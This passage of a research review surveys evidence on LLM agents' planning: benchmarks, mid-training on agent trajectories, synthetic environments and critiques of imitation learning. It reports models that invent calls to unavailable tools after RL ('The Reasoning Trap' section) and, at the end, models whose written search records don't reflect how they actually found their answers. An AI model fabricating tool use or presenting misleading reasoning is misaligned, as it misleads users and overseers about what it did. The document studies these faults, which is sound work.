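Zhang and colleagues tested nine models with both less and more reasoning. Averaged over both kinds of task, all nine did better with more reasoning, so the benefit of written reasoning extends to planning with tools. GPT-5.2's average rose from 4.5% to 44.6%, but five of the nine models gained less than 10 points.

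Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 26.3%, higher than 11 of the 16 reasoning models, and it did no better at shopping when it used reasoning. Some of its planning ability therefore comes from another source. That source may be Anthropic's agent training, though the benchmark results can't confirm it.

Skill at formal planning was also a poor predictor of skill with tools. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 of the 360 PDDL tasks, compared with 205 for GPT-5, but it got only 0.7% of the travel tasks completely right, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5. The travel tasks require abilities that the PDDL tasks don't test, such as knowing which facts to look up and copying prices correctly into the final budget.

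Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on. Some agents never checked travel times, and some found the right price but wrote down a different one. Others broke constraints the user hadn't mentioned, for example by booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left. Most often, agents failed to fit separate choices into a consistent whole. The researchers counted this fault 101 times in the 80 travel runs and 52 times in the 60 shopping runs, so planning was still the main problem, at least on these tasks.

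Newer models have improved quickly. On the later leaderboard from Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5% of travel tasks completely right, compared with 22.7% for Opus 4.5. With reasoning turned off, Qwen-3.5-Plus got 26.3%, compared with a best score of 6.7% without reasoning in January. The travel scores are comparable because models that appear in both versions of the benchmark have identical travel scores, although the shopping scores changed. Longer reasoning at the time of use can't explain the gain without reasoning, which could come from the developers' reasoning training, their agent data or both.

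### When reasoning makes an agent worse

More reasoning can also do harm. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes agents that rely on their own predictions when they should be seeking or using feedback from the environment. In the delivery example, such an agent might write several pages about when the gate probably opens instead of messaging the driver. The paper found that reasoning models at the time consistently relied more on their internal simulations than on feedback from the environment.

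Later results suggest that reasoning doesn't have to cause this problem. On *DeepPlanning*'s travel tasks, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's tool calls slightly, from about 80 to 73 per task, while its plans improved. The reasoning seems to have replaced wasted searches. GPT-5.2 had the best travel scores in January and made about 224 calls per task, so a model can reason at length and still make many tool calls.

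Some of the text that reasoning models write may be unnecessary. *CRISP* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly and then tested it on *DeepPlanning*. For the first 70 steps of training, the share of correct products in its shopping baskets stayed within the original model's normal variation. However, the model found only about a quarter of the right products, so shorter reasoning might hurt a stronger agent more.

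Invented tool calls are a more serious problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 296 requests that they couldn't answer without a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a named village. In one test the model had no tools, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

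Copies of Qwen2.5-7B were trained on tool-use tasks with GRPO, the group-based RL method described earlier. One called tools directly, and another had to reason before each call.

| Training | Invented tools when it had none | Invented or misused tools when it had an irrelevant one | Average reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
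| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The copy that reasoned also became better at real tool use, and its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calls rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. A developer who looked only at ordinary agent benchmarks would have missed the damage.

Yin and colleagues attribute the rise in invented tool calls more to the reasoning than to the RL. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the copy that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better and may have picked up a stronger habit of calling tools. Their mathematics experiment is more convincing. When they used RL to train the same model on school mathematics, without tools, it also invented calls more often.

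The effect was smaller in the newer Qwen3 models. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, it invented one for 4.1% of requests with reasoning off and 5.4% with reasoning on, a difference of about four requests. When it had an irrelevant tool, turning on reasoning raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

Instructions in the prompt barely reduced invented tool calls. Training the model to prefer honest answers over invented calls worked better, but it also made the model noticeably worse at tasks it could complete. Rewards for completing tool tasks or for correct mathematics don't teach a model to report that a tool is missing. This strengthens the case for training on some impossible tasks and rewarding the agent for refusing them.

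## What happens when agent data is added at large scale?

The training sets described so far are small by developers' standards. Most contain a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of examples, and the first attempts to tune agents used fewer than 2,000 trajectories. Since 2025, developers have added hundreds of billions of tokens of agent data and built thousands of practice environments. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so it is hard to tell from its scores how much the agent data helped. But a few developers have published comparisons in which the data is the main difference.

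### Planning data made without running a tool

AgentFounder, a model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, answers research questions by searching the web. Its developers, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), argue that an ordinary base model has to learn too much at once during fine-tuning, both what agents do and how to copy one expert's way of doing it. They added a mid-training stage on agent data so that the model would learn the basics before fine-tuning.

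Running real searches for every example would have cost too much at this scale, so the researchers generated the new material offline. A language model first sorts facts from web pages and old search results by the person, place or thing they are about. It then combines several facts into a question that doesn't name its subject. One question, built from facts about Paris, describes an air show named after a city with a museum that has a pyramid in front. The answer is the buyer that placed as many firm orders for aircraft as options there, Riyadh Air.

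For each question, a model writes an analysis of the problem and a first action, such as a search query, but nobody runs the search. Another model judges whether that action would probably find the necessary facts. This check removed 43.5% of the samples and raised the share of correct samples among those left from 50% to 82%.

Other examples cover the end of a search, when the agent must combine what it has found. The model guesses an answer from its own knowledge, then corrects its reasoning using the facts the question was built from. Su and colleagues keep the result only if the final answer is right.

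The training data also includes text built from old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a model generates several other actions the agent could have taken and shuffles them with the real one. The text then gives the agent's choice and its real result, and ends with whether the run succeeded. This is meant to teach the trained model to choose between options instead of memorising a sequence. However, the chosen option is always the one the agent originally took, even if an alternative would have been better, because nobody tried the alternatives.

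### The same fine-tuning with and without mid-training

To measure the effect, Su and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, one with the mid-training and one without. Both versions were fine-tuned on the same data, using three recipes that combined conversations and agent trajectories in different ways. The table shows first-attempt scores without and with mid-training. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online.

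| Fine-tuning recipe | BrowseComp | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% → 31.4% | 29.8% → 35.6% | 67.0% → 72.8% | 23.5% → 30.4% |
| B | 28.6% → 39.9% | 35.6% → 43.3% | 71.8% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| C | 24.5% → 38.8% | 36.7% → 44.3% | 68.9% → 71.8% | 27.9% → 28.9% |

All 12 scores rose, by about 6 points on average. The largest gains were on BrowseComp, whose questions resemble the one about Riyadh Air. The test used only GAIA's 103 text questions, so the smallest gain on GAIA amounts to a single question.

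Su and colleagues also varied the amount of mid-training from zero to 315 billion tokens, using recipe A. The average share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, but nearly half of that gain (3.8 points) came from the first 15 billion tokens. Two of the later improvements coincided with the introduction of much longer training examples, which may have helped as much as the extra tokens did.

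In a smaller comparison, two versions of the model each trained on about 50 billion tokens, one using only the examples written without tools and the other also using the reworked trajectories. The examples written without tools raised first-attempt scores on BrowseComp, its Chinese version and GAIA by 4.5 to 7.2 points over the model without mid-training. Including the trajectories raised one of these scores by a further 3.1 points, lowered another by 2.9 and left the third unchanged. Written plans and reasoning were therefore enough for most of the benefit, even without responses from an environment. This is encouraging for planning data, although Su and colleagues didn't test the plans separately from the reasoning about collected facts.

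Mid-training also lowered the loss in fine-tuning. After 1,340 steps of fine-tuning, the loss was 0.866 without mid-training and 0.795 with 315 billion tokens of it, which means that the typical probability the model gave to each correct token rose from about 42% to 45%. But the mid-training data included trajectories left over from earlier fine-tuning, so the model had already been trained on similar text. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts the experts' text, so the evidence that it became a better agent comes from the benchmark scores.

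The experiment did not include a comparison model trained on 315 billion tokens of other data. Training on ordinary web pages about the same subjects might have produced part of the gain.

### Agent data in a very small model

Tencent tried the same approach with a model small enough for a phone or laptop. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) trained a model of about 2 billion parameters on general text, then on more science and code, and finally on a mixture that was about 60% agent trajectories. Tencent made 200 billion tokens of these trajectories, including 70 billion from coding, 60 billion from web research and 20 billion from mathematics. Many of the trajectories divide the work into analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary.

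Tencent's base model scored 37.9% on the coding part of APTBench, a test of agent skills for models that haven't been fine-tuned. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which is twice the size of Tencent's model, scored 41.9%. The three models ranked in the same order on the other parts of the test, which cover web research, mathematics and tool use.

The models compared here also differ in architecture, vocabulary and general training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the trajectories. APTBench also replaces most of the agent's work with multiple-choice questions and short completions. In the planning part of its mathematics section, the model must name the "atomic ability" most important for solving a problem. Tencent had built its mathematical trajectories around a list of such abilities, so its model had an unusual advantage on those questions.

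### A small share of agent records among ordinary code

The best evidence on how specific the data must be comes from Nvidia's Nemotron models. The mid-training recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* takes about 65% of its tokens from ordinary software development, including proposed code changes with the discussion around them, whole repositories, edit histories and automatic build logs. Another 20% repeats earlier pretraining data, 5% is other long text, and only 10% is agent trajectories.

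Nvidia's researchers mid-trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this mixture and another on a version without the trajectories. They then gave both copies and the original model the same fine-tuning on agent data. SWE-bench measures how well an agent fixes reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench measures how well it completes tasks on a command line. The last column shows the average SWE-bench Verified score across six harnesses.

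| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified, six harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Software data without trajectories | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| Full mixture | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trajectories accounted for 3 of the 3.8 points gained, although they made up only a tenth of the mixture. Data about software, including data that showed how people had changed their code, was therefore not enough without records of an agent using tools and reacting to the results. This supports the argument that ordinary text lacks some of what a model needs to learn to act as an agent.

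This small number of trajectories made a difference even though the fine-tuning already consisted mostly of them. Tripling the fine-tuning of the original model, from 33 billion tokens to 100 billion, raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 2.6 points. The roughly 10 billion tokens of trajectories in the mid-training added slightly more, even though Nvidia had saved its best ones for fine-tuning. The gain may come from training on trajectories earlier or from greater variety. The researchers didn't try using the extra tokens for longer fine-tuning. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

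The last column shows a much larger effect. The score rose by only 3.8 points in OpenHands, the harness used for the main SWE-bench results, but by an average of about 13 points in the other five harnesses. The original model could already fix many of these problems in OpenHands but did much worse when the surrounding software changed. Much of the benefit therefore came from using an existing skill in more settings, as with many of the early gains from imitation.

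Models also learned some skills from ordinary software data. In one test, the model receives a file's complete edit history and must produce the final version, which requires tracking the file's state over many changes. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training, the model reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly when half the data consisted of edit histories and similar changes, and 1.3% when none of it did. Models failed at this kind of tracking in the running-sum experiment. But scores on this test didn't reliably predict how well the model would perform as an agent after fine-tuning, so practising one component of a task doesn't guarantee better performance on the whole task.

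Results on some tests continued to improve with more mid-training. In a separate run of 500 billion tokens, most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion, while the score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose throughout, from 55.8% to 62.8%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the share of runs that failed because the agent filled its context window fell from 4.1% to 0.6%.

The larger Nemotron model, with 120 billion parameters, gained less on familiar tests. After 280 billion tokens of training and full fine-tuning, it improved by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost 1.1 on Multilingual and 2.1 on Pro. Its clearest gain was on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written from scratch, where it rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, about twice the usual variation between runs. If the result holds up, agent data may help stronger models mainly on long tasks.

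Similar recipes are now common, but their effects are harder to judge. The Nemotron researchers note that reports on GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, two large Chinese models, describe mid-training on more than a trillion tokens each but don't fully explain the recipes. They also describe Kimi-Dev, which was trained on about 150 billion tokens of code changes and synthetic agent interactions and then needed far fewer fine-tuning tokens than its original base model to reach the same agent performance. daVinci-Dev matched Kimi-Dev with less than half as many mid-training tokens by using data that more closely resembled trajectories.

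### Generating a task with its tools and its checker

Mid-training mostly uses records of what agents have done or might do. Practice with rewards requires environments, and a person can't write thousands of them quickly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek had an agent build them.

The agent starts with a type of task, such as planning a trip, and collects relevant data from the internet into a database. It then writes tools, such as functions that list a city's hotels or look up a restaurant's rating. Next, it writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solving program can use only the tools, not the database, so a successful run proves that an agent could solve the task too. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent repairs one of the two programs. It then makes the task harder, adding tools if needed, and updates both programs.

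In one example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Other rules apply if the hotel is cheaper. A city with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions allows 1.47 million plans for one day alone (20 × 50 × 49 × 30), but checking a plan takes only a few look-ups.

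DeepSeek kept a synthetic task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks it used for RL. Most of the others involved searching the web or repairing code with real tools. On a sample of 50 of the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek's previous model solved 12% on its first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

To test whether this practice transferred, DeepSeek trained a supervised fine-tuned copy of V3.2 with RL on only the synthetic tasks, with written reasoning turned off. The copy improved substantially on three benchmarks whose environments and tools weren't in the RL training: Tau2Bench (the customer-service test τ²-bench), MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. The two MCP benchmarks test agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to other software. A model whose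 agent practice covered only search and code didn't improve on these three benchmarks.

This is better evidence of transfer than most of the small RL experiments provide, because it involves a very large model and many more environments. It also suggests that extra practice in search and code doesn't produce a general agent. But the model with that practice was V3.2-Exp, an earlier DeepSeek release, not another copy of the same fine-tuned model, so the difference could reflect other parts of their training as well as the choice of tasks. The comparison of the fine-tuned copy before and after RL is better controlled, and it shows that practice on the synthetic tasks helped.

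### Why more of the same data can make an agent worse

DeepSeek's result raises the question of whether developers should collect more data or more kinds of data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DIVE* with Qwen3-8B and 373 working tools for general research, finance, biology, medicine and academic work.

To avoid impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 uses tools before writing a question. It receives a starting subject, such as the cancer drug erlotinib, with 15 to 50 tools and a few sample questions. It calls the tools and writes a question that their results can answer. It then collects more evidence and makes the question more demanding, for three rounds in all. Because the answer comes from actual tool results, the task is solvable and a program can check the answer.

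In the main comparison, some models each trained on 12,000 examples drawn from one to four specialist subjects. Others trained on 12,000 to 48,000 examples of web research with the same two tools, search and browse. The models trained on varied examples did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, even with a quarter as many examples. On most of those benchmarks, models trained on the largest web-research sets also did worse than those trained on smaller ones.

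The full training used 48,000 copied trajectories, followed by RL on 3,200 tasks that the model could solve only some of the time. The table includes WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size and was trained for web research, and the larger open OpenAI model that supplied the trajectories.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | WebExplorer-8B | *DIVE*, copying only | *DIVE*, copying then RL | Teacher, GPT-OSS-120B |
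|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 22.4% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 38.4% | 17.8% | 50.2% | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.8% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 62.0% |
| Toolathlon (many applications) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 9.8% |

Specialised training improved WebExplorer's web research but left it 5.8 points below the original Qwen3-8B on average across the other four benchmarks. Nearly all of that loss comes from MedAgentBench, where agents must write commands in an unusual format. WebExplorer may have become worse at adapting its format rather than at deciding what to do. The prior fine-tuning that harmed performance in Sokoban similarly weakened abilities it didn't cover.

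Part of the varied examples' advantage over the larger set may come from practising subjects that the benchmarks test. The varied examples cover finance and medicine, as do several of the benchmarks, while the larger set covers only web research. On SWE-bench and Toolathlon, which are further from the training data, copying raised the scores by only 2.4 and 3.8 points, and RL then added 5.1 and 3.6 points.

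A second comparison reduces this problem by starting both sides with finance. As the training set grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples, Chen and colleagues either varied which finance tools appeared together or added tools from other subjects. New combinations of finance tools helped at first but soon stopped adding much, while new kinds of tools kept helping. So variety in what the tools could do mattered more than variety in how they were combined.

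### Better training from the same tasks

Variety can also come from existing tasks. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) generated 8,172 tool servers with almost 65,000 tools and combined them into 11,884 long tasks, typically with 20 stages. They then studied how to get more from a fixed set of tasks.

Mao and colleagues had a stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, carry out the tasks and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting trajectories. At first, all the trajectories came from one harness. They then added trajectories from a second and a third.

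| Harnesses in the training data | Toolathlon-Verified | AutomationBench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32.4% | 13.7% | 61.3% |
| ReAct and OpenClaw | 39.5% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| ReAct, OpenClaw and Hermes | 46.0% | 26.5% | 64.0% |

The tasks were the same throughout, so the model didn't improve by seeing new kinds of work. It may have benefited partly from more trajectories, since each harness produced its own, but the Nemotron results also suggest that using a variety of harnesses helps.

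Faults in the generated environments also affected training. A tool may return an error because its program is broken, or a checker may reject a correct result. An agent that trains on such cases can learn to avoid correct actions. Mao and colleagues used the records of each run to decide whether the agent, the tool, the task or the checker was at fault, then repaired the faulty part and ran the tasks again. Three rounds of repair cut the share of failed tool calls in the selected trajectories from 1.76% to 0.96%. In a long task with 100 calls, these rates imply one or two errors per trajectory. With the same tasks and the same number of attempts, the trained model's scores on the three benchmarks rose by 3.7 to 5.3 points.

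Checkers for each stage of a task helped with RL too. With a single reward for the whole run, the agent in the delivery example got equal credit for going to the wrong depot and for recovering. Mao and colleagues found that this kind of reward lowered their 8B model's Tau2Bench score from 59.7% to 56.6%. The score rose to 62.3% when they compared several attempts at each stage separately, starting from the same point. Generating a task in parts, with a checker for each, makes this comparison possible.

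The finished models did far better than Alibaba's smaller general-purpose versions. On Tau2Bench, for example, the 14B model scored 67.6%, compared with 32.4% for Qwen3-14B. But the largest one didn't beat Alibaba's own version of the same model on any of the three main benchmarks. On Tau2Bench, it scored 74.3% and Alibaba's version scored 81.2%. The test conditions may have differed slightly. Even so, training on a large collection of specialised agent data did no better than a leading developer's full training, as also happened with the 70-billion-parameter model in *AgentRefine*.

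### Why the gains are hard to attribute to better planning

Most of the benchmarks in these studies resemble the training data in some way. AgentFounder was trained on questions with disguised subjects and improved most on BrowseComp, which contains similar questions. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks require the agent to call functions, as do the three benchmarks on which its model improved. Developers try to prevent direct copying. Nvidia, for instance, removed the repositories used in SWE-bench from its data. This stops a model from memorising the answers, but bug repair is still a familiar kind of task.

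Training on similar subject matter doesn't guarantee success, however. DeepSeek used trip planning as its example of a synthetic task, yet V3.2 got almost none of the travel tasks in *DeepPlanning* completely right, even with maximum reasoning. Those tasks are stricter than the Hangzhou trip, and the model may have practised on only a few trips. Still, the result shows that an agent can be far from reliable at planning even after its developer has generated environments to teach it.

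Another difficulty is that much of the data comes from stronger models, which may pass on all kinds of skills. *WEFT* used Kimi K3, the Nemotron researchers took most of their fine-tuning trajectories from GLM-5.2, and *DIVE* used one model to write the tasks and another to solve them. A student model might improve because it copied its teacher's general competence, including habits unrelated to planning. Copying also can't explain how the teacher got its own skills, or how a developer with the best model should improve it.

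Some comparisons deal with this problem better than others. *DIVE*'s varied and narrow training sets used the same teacher, so the teacher doesn't explain the difference in their results. The same applies to the added harnesses in *WEFT*. *DIVE*'s 8B model also equalled its teacher on the Finance Agent Benchmark after RL and beat it on another finance test, so it wasn't limited to what it copied. DeepSeek's comparison before and after RL depends least on a stronger teacher, because the model learned from its own attempts at tasks that a DeepSeek agent generated.

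None of this evidence comes from the leading American laboratories, whose models are the best agents. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites, which shows that the company expects them to be useful, but not how much they have helped. OpenAI and its competitors publish benchmark scores for finished models but very few comparisons of the same model with and without a particular kind of training data. Outsiders therefore have to extrapolate from smaller or less capable models. This can be misleading, since the larger Nemotron model gained less than the smaller one.

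### Does this amount to building in skills one at a time?

Patel's objection to teaching models each skill in advance applies directly to this work. A collection of 65,000 tools could be seen as what he was criticising, since a new employee doesn't practise using thousands of programs before starting work.

Barnett and colleagues expect broad practice to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so developers wouldn't have to teach every skill separately. Preparing a model for common software can also pay for itself even if a better way of learning arrives in a few years. Each person has to learn a spreadsheet program separately, but a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies. This economic argument rebuts Patel's charge that the work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, but not his argument that needing such training means human-level AI isn't close.

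*DIVE* offers some support for Barnett and colleagues, because it suggests that not every skill has to be taught separately. After practice with finance, biology, medicine and research tools, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 10.8% to 18.3%. A model of the same size trained specifically on software scored 19.5%, but its MedAgentBench score fell from 38.4% to 14.2%, a loss the broadly trained model avoided. Both models still scored far below the larger teacher's 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so the skill they gained was modest.

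The Nemotron harness tests address the dispute more directly, because they keep the work the same and change only the software around the model. Without mid-training, the smaller model fixed 59.7% of the problems in OpenHands but only 42.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. That is a drop of almost a third, whereas a programmer who switched editors might be slow for a few days but could still fix the same bugs. Mid-training raised the Codex score to 61.1%. However, Codex was the most common harness in an early count of the trajectories, accounting for 19% of them, so the gain looks like a skill specific to that harness.

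The other harnesses fit that explanation less well. Claude Code accounted for only 1.3% of the trajectories in the same count, yet its score rose by 14.9 points. The score in Pi, which the count doesn't list by name, rose by 14.2 points to 59.9%. Some trajectories had generic or unknown labels, so Pi may not have been entirely new to the model, but the gains didn't depend on large amounts of practice with each harness. The score in Hermes, which is also missing from the list, rose by 6.7 points to 50.0%, still well below the 63.5% in OpenHands. So the model had learned something general about working in unfamiliar software, but it still couldn't adapt to a new harness as readily as Patel expects a person to.

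## Does the training teach planning or only the look of it?

When changing the software around an agent lowers its score, training may have taught it to repeat familiar sequences but not to plan. Some of the critics' arguments for this view concern language models in general, while others concern a specific fault in how models learn from examples, which developers may be able to fix.

### Planning as retrieval

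The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group built PlanBench. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds something similar to its training text, word by word. Its plan for a delivery is therefore a blend of many deliveries, and may look sensible even if the van unloads a parcel that was never loaded.

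Kambhampati distinguishes knowing which actions exist and what each requires from combining them so that one step doesn't spoil another. He thinks language models supply plenty of the knowledge but don't combine the actions this way. The failure is easy to miss in a wedding plan, because people fill in the gaps as they go instead of executing the plan line by line.

Fine-tuning on solved problems doesn't change his verdict. He accepts that enough examples might produce better guesses, but he argues that this only converts planning into memory lookup. He compares it to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. A good answer may once have shown how a candidate thinks, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has practised. In early tests, fine-tuning made no major difference to the models' poor results, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), from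 the same group.

Kambhampati's own test could count against his view. His group disguised the names in its planning problems, which should hurt retrieval but not planning, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. But the best models of 2026 do only slightly worse when random strings replace the names, which is evidence of something more than retrieval. Some of their valid plans are also hundreds of actions long, and a loose blend of remembered plans would almost certainly break a rule somewhere over that length.

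A defender could make the weaker claim that these models retrieve a method, such as putting every block on the table before building the required stacks. But applying a general method to a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks is much of what people mean by planning. If the weaker claim is right, models should fail only where no familiar method fits, as Belcamino and colleagues' small model did when it scored 82.9% in familiar domains and 0% in new ones.

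Kambhampati also sets a stricter standard, "principled reasoning", in which the planner can establish from first principles that its plan is correct. Conventional planners meet that standard, but language models don't, and neither do most people planning a trip. Whether to call it planning without such a guarantee is largely a question of terminology. The proposal to train on planning data depends on whether performance holds when names, rules and lengths change. A courier company loses nothing if its agent merely "retrieves" good routes, provided it still does so after the company opens a depot in another city. How the agent produces the routes matters to the company mainly because it can help predict when the agent will fail.

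He recommends having a language model propose plans while a separate program checks them and sends back the errors, which fits this practical standard. RL on problems with a checker uses part of this idea, but the model usually works without the checker after training.

### A shortcut that hides the hard choice

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes a more specific argument that applies directly to supervised fine-tuning on plans. Its test uses a star-shaped map with several paths leading out from a central point. The model gets a start, a goal and the map's connections in random order, and has to write the path from start to goal.

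Suppose one path runs from 5 through 12 and 40 to 3, and the other from 5 through 31 and 8 to 27. If the goal is 27, the right answer is 5, 31, 8, 27. In imitation training, the model learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. After the starting 5, it makes three predictions.

| Node to predict | Part of the answer it can already see | Easiest way to get it right |
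|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | Work back from 27, or follow both paths to their ends |
| 8 | 5, 31 | Find the connection that leaves 31 |
| 27 | 5, 31, 8 | Find the connection that leaves 8 |

Only node 31 requires planning. For the others, the model can look up the previous node and copy the node that follows it, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

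The shortcut is easy to learn, and once the model has it, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the first choice. In principle, that loss could still teach the model to work backwards from 27 to 8 and from 8 to 31. But working backwards helps only if every look-up in the chain is right, so a half-learned version does no better than guessing. If there were five look-ups and ten possible operations for each, training would have to find the right one of 100,000 combinations, with no sign of which ones were nearly right.

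Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on up to 200,000 maps: GPT-2, a smaller model with a similar design, and a model with a different architecture. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than chance, getting about half right when the maps had two paths and about a fifth right when they had five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed the path from that node to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

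The models followed a route almost perfectly but chose it by guessing, which is different from the buildup of small mistakes that the horizon formula describes. With two paths, a second attempt would often find the right one. With ten such choices in a plan, guessing would get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts.

As a remedy, Bachmann and Nagarajan advocate training the model to predict several tokens ahead. They replaced the earlier parts of the answer with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to work out the whole path from the map. On some of the easier maps, it then learned the first choice too, and GPT-2 learned the path backwards from the goal. On most maps, though, the models couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examined the task, also notes that the method didn't work consistently.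 Having the model write the path in reverse worked much better, because that direction involves no choices.

Writing in reverse also suggests the best reply to the argument, which is that a model can reason before it acts. It can write that 27 follows 8 and 8 follows 31, and the first move is then another easy look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that reasoning of this kind in the training data can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable. Their argument is therefore stronger against bare lists of actions, such as a planner's solutions in PDDL, than against trajectories with written reasoning. But the reasoning has to include the look-ahead. If an example begins "I'll take the road to 31", the model has to guess the first move in its reasoning instead, which is no easier to learn.

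### An expert who already knew the answer

Trajectories have a different weakness if the expert had information the agent won't have. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so in every recording the opened box contains the prize.

A model that imitates these recordings has no information about where the prize is. It opens each box half the time, as the expert does overall. But it then processes its own choice as if the expert had made it, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

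The error can even survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, there are five buttons. The expert presses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best button pays out on 75% of presses and the others on 25%. Suppose the model presses a button and gets nothing. If it treats that press as the expert's, the probability that this is the best button becomes

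(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

Before the press, the probability was only one in five, so a failure has made the button look better. The correct calculation leaves out the expert's habits, because the model's own press reveals nothing about which button is best:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

With the wrong calculation, two of three sample runs of 20 presses settled on a poor button, while all three runs with the correct calculation found the best one. The same error may help explain why the smallest Gemma model in Schmied and colleagues' bandit games kept repeating actions that earned little.

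The correction is to treat the model's actions as interventions, which can affect what happens next but aren't evidence of what was already true. To teach this, Ortega and colleagues would let the model act and then have the expert say what they would have done at that point. Training moves the model towards the expert's answer, while the run continues from the model's own action. The expert has to be available during training because recordings alone aren't enough in general, however many there are. A recording can't show what would have happened after the model opened the other box.

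Ortega and colleagues also note that the problem is negligible when the agent's observations reveal what the expert knew. A trajectory in which the agent looks up the parcel before sending the van is safe to copy in this respect, because the record includes the reason for the action. RL should largely avoid the problem too, since the agent practises with only the information it will have in use. The problem is most worrying for synthetic records whose author could see the outcome. When Zeng and colleagues had a model invent a history for each finished repository, the invented programmer could start with the right file because the finished code already existed. An agent that copies such choices may skip the search it needs.

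### Reasoning borrowed from another problem

Even if written reasoning is the way around the star-map shortcut, its content may not matter. The evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others learned to write a search record before the solution, taken from A*, a standard algorithm that lists the squares it considers. For another set, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze.

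| Training examples (500,000 mazes) | New mazes of the same kind | After further RL |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Solutions with the correct search record | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Solutions with another maze's search record | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The irrelevant records helped as much as the correct ones. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the shuffled version did far better on a new kind of cave (95.4% against 62.1%). Fine-tuning the pretrained model Qwen3-8B gave broadly similar results.

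Even models that learned from correct records didn't always search correctly. After RL that rewarded only the answer, the cave-trained model solved 89.1% of cave mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A record that reads like a careful search is therefore poor evidence that the model searched.

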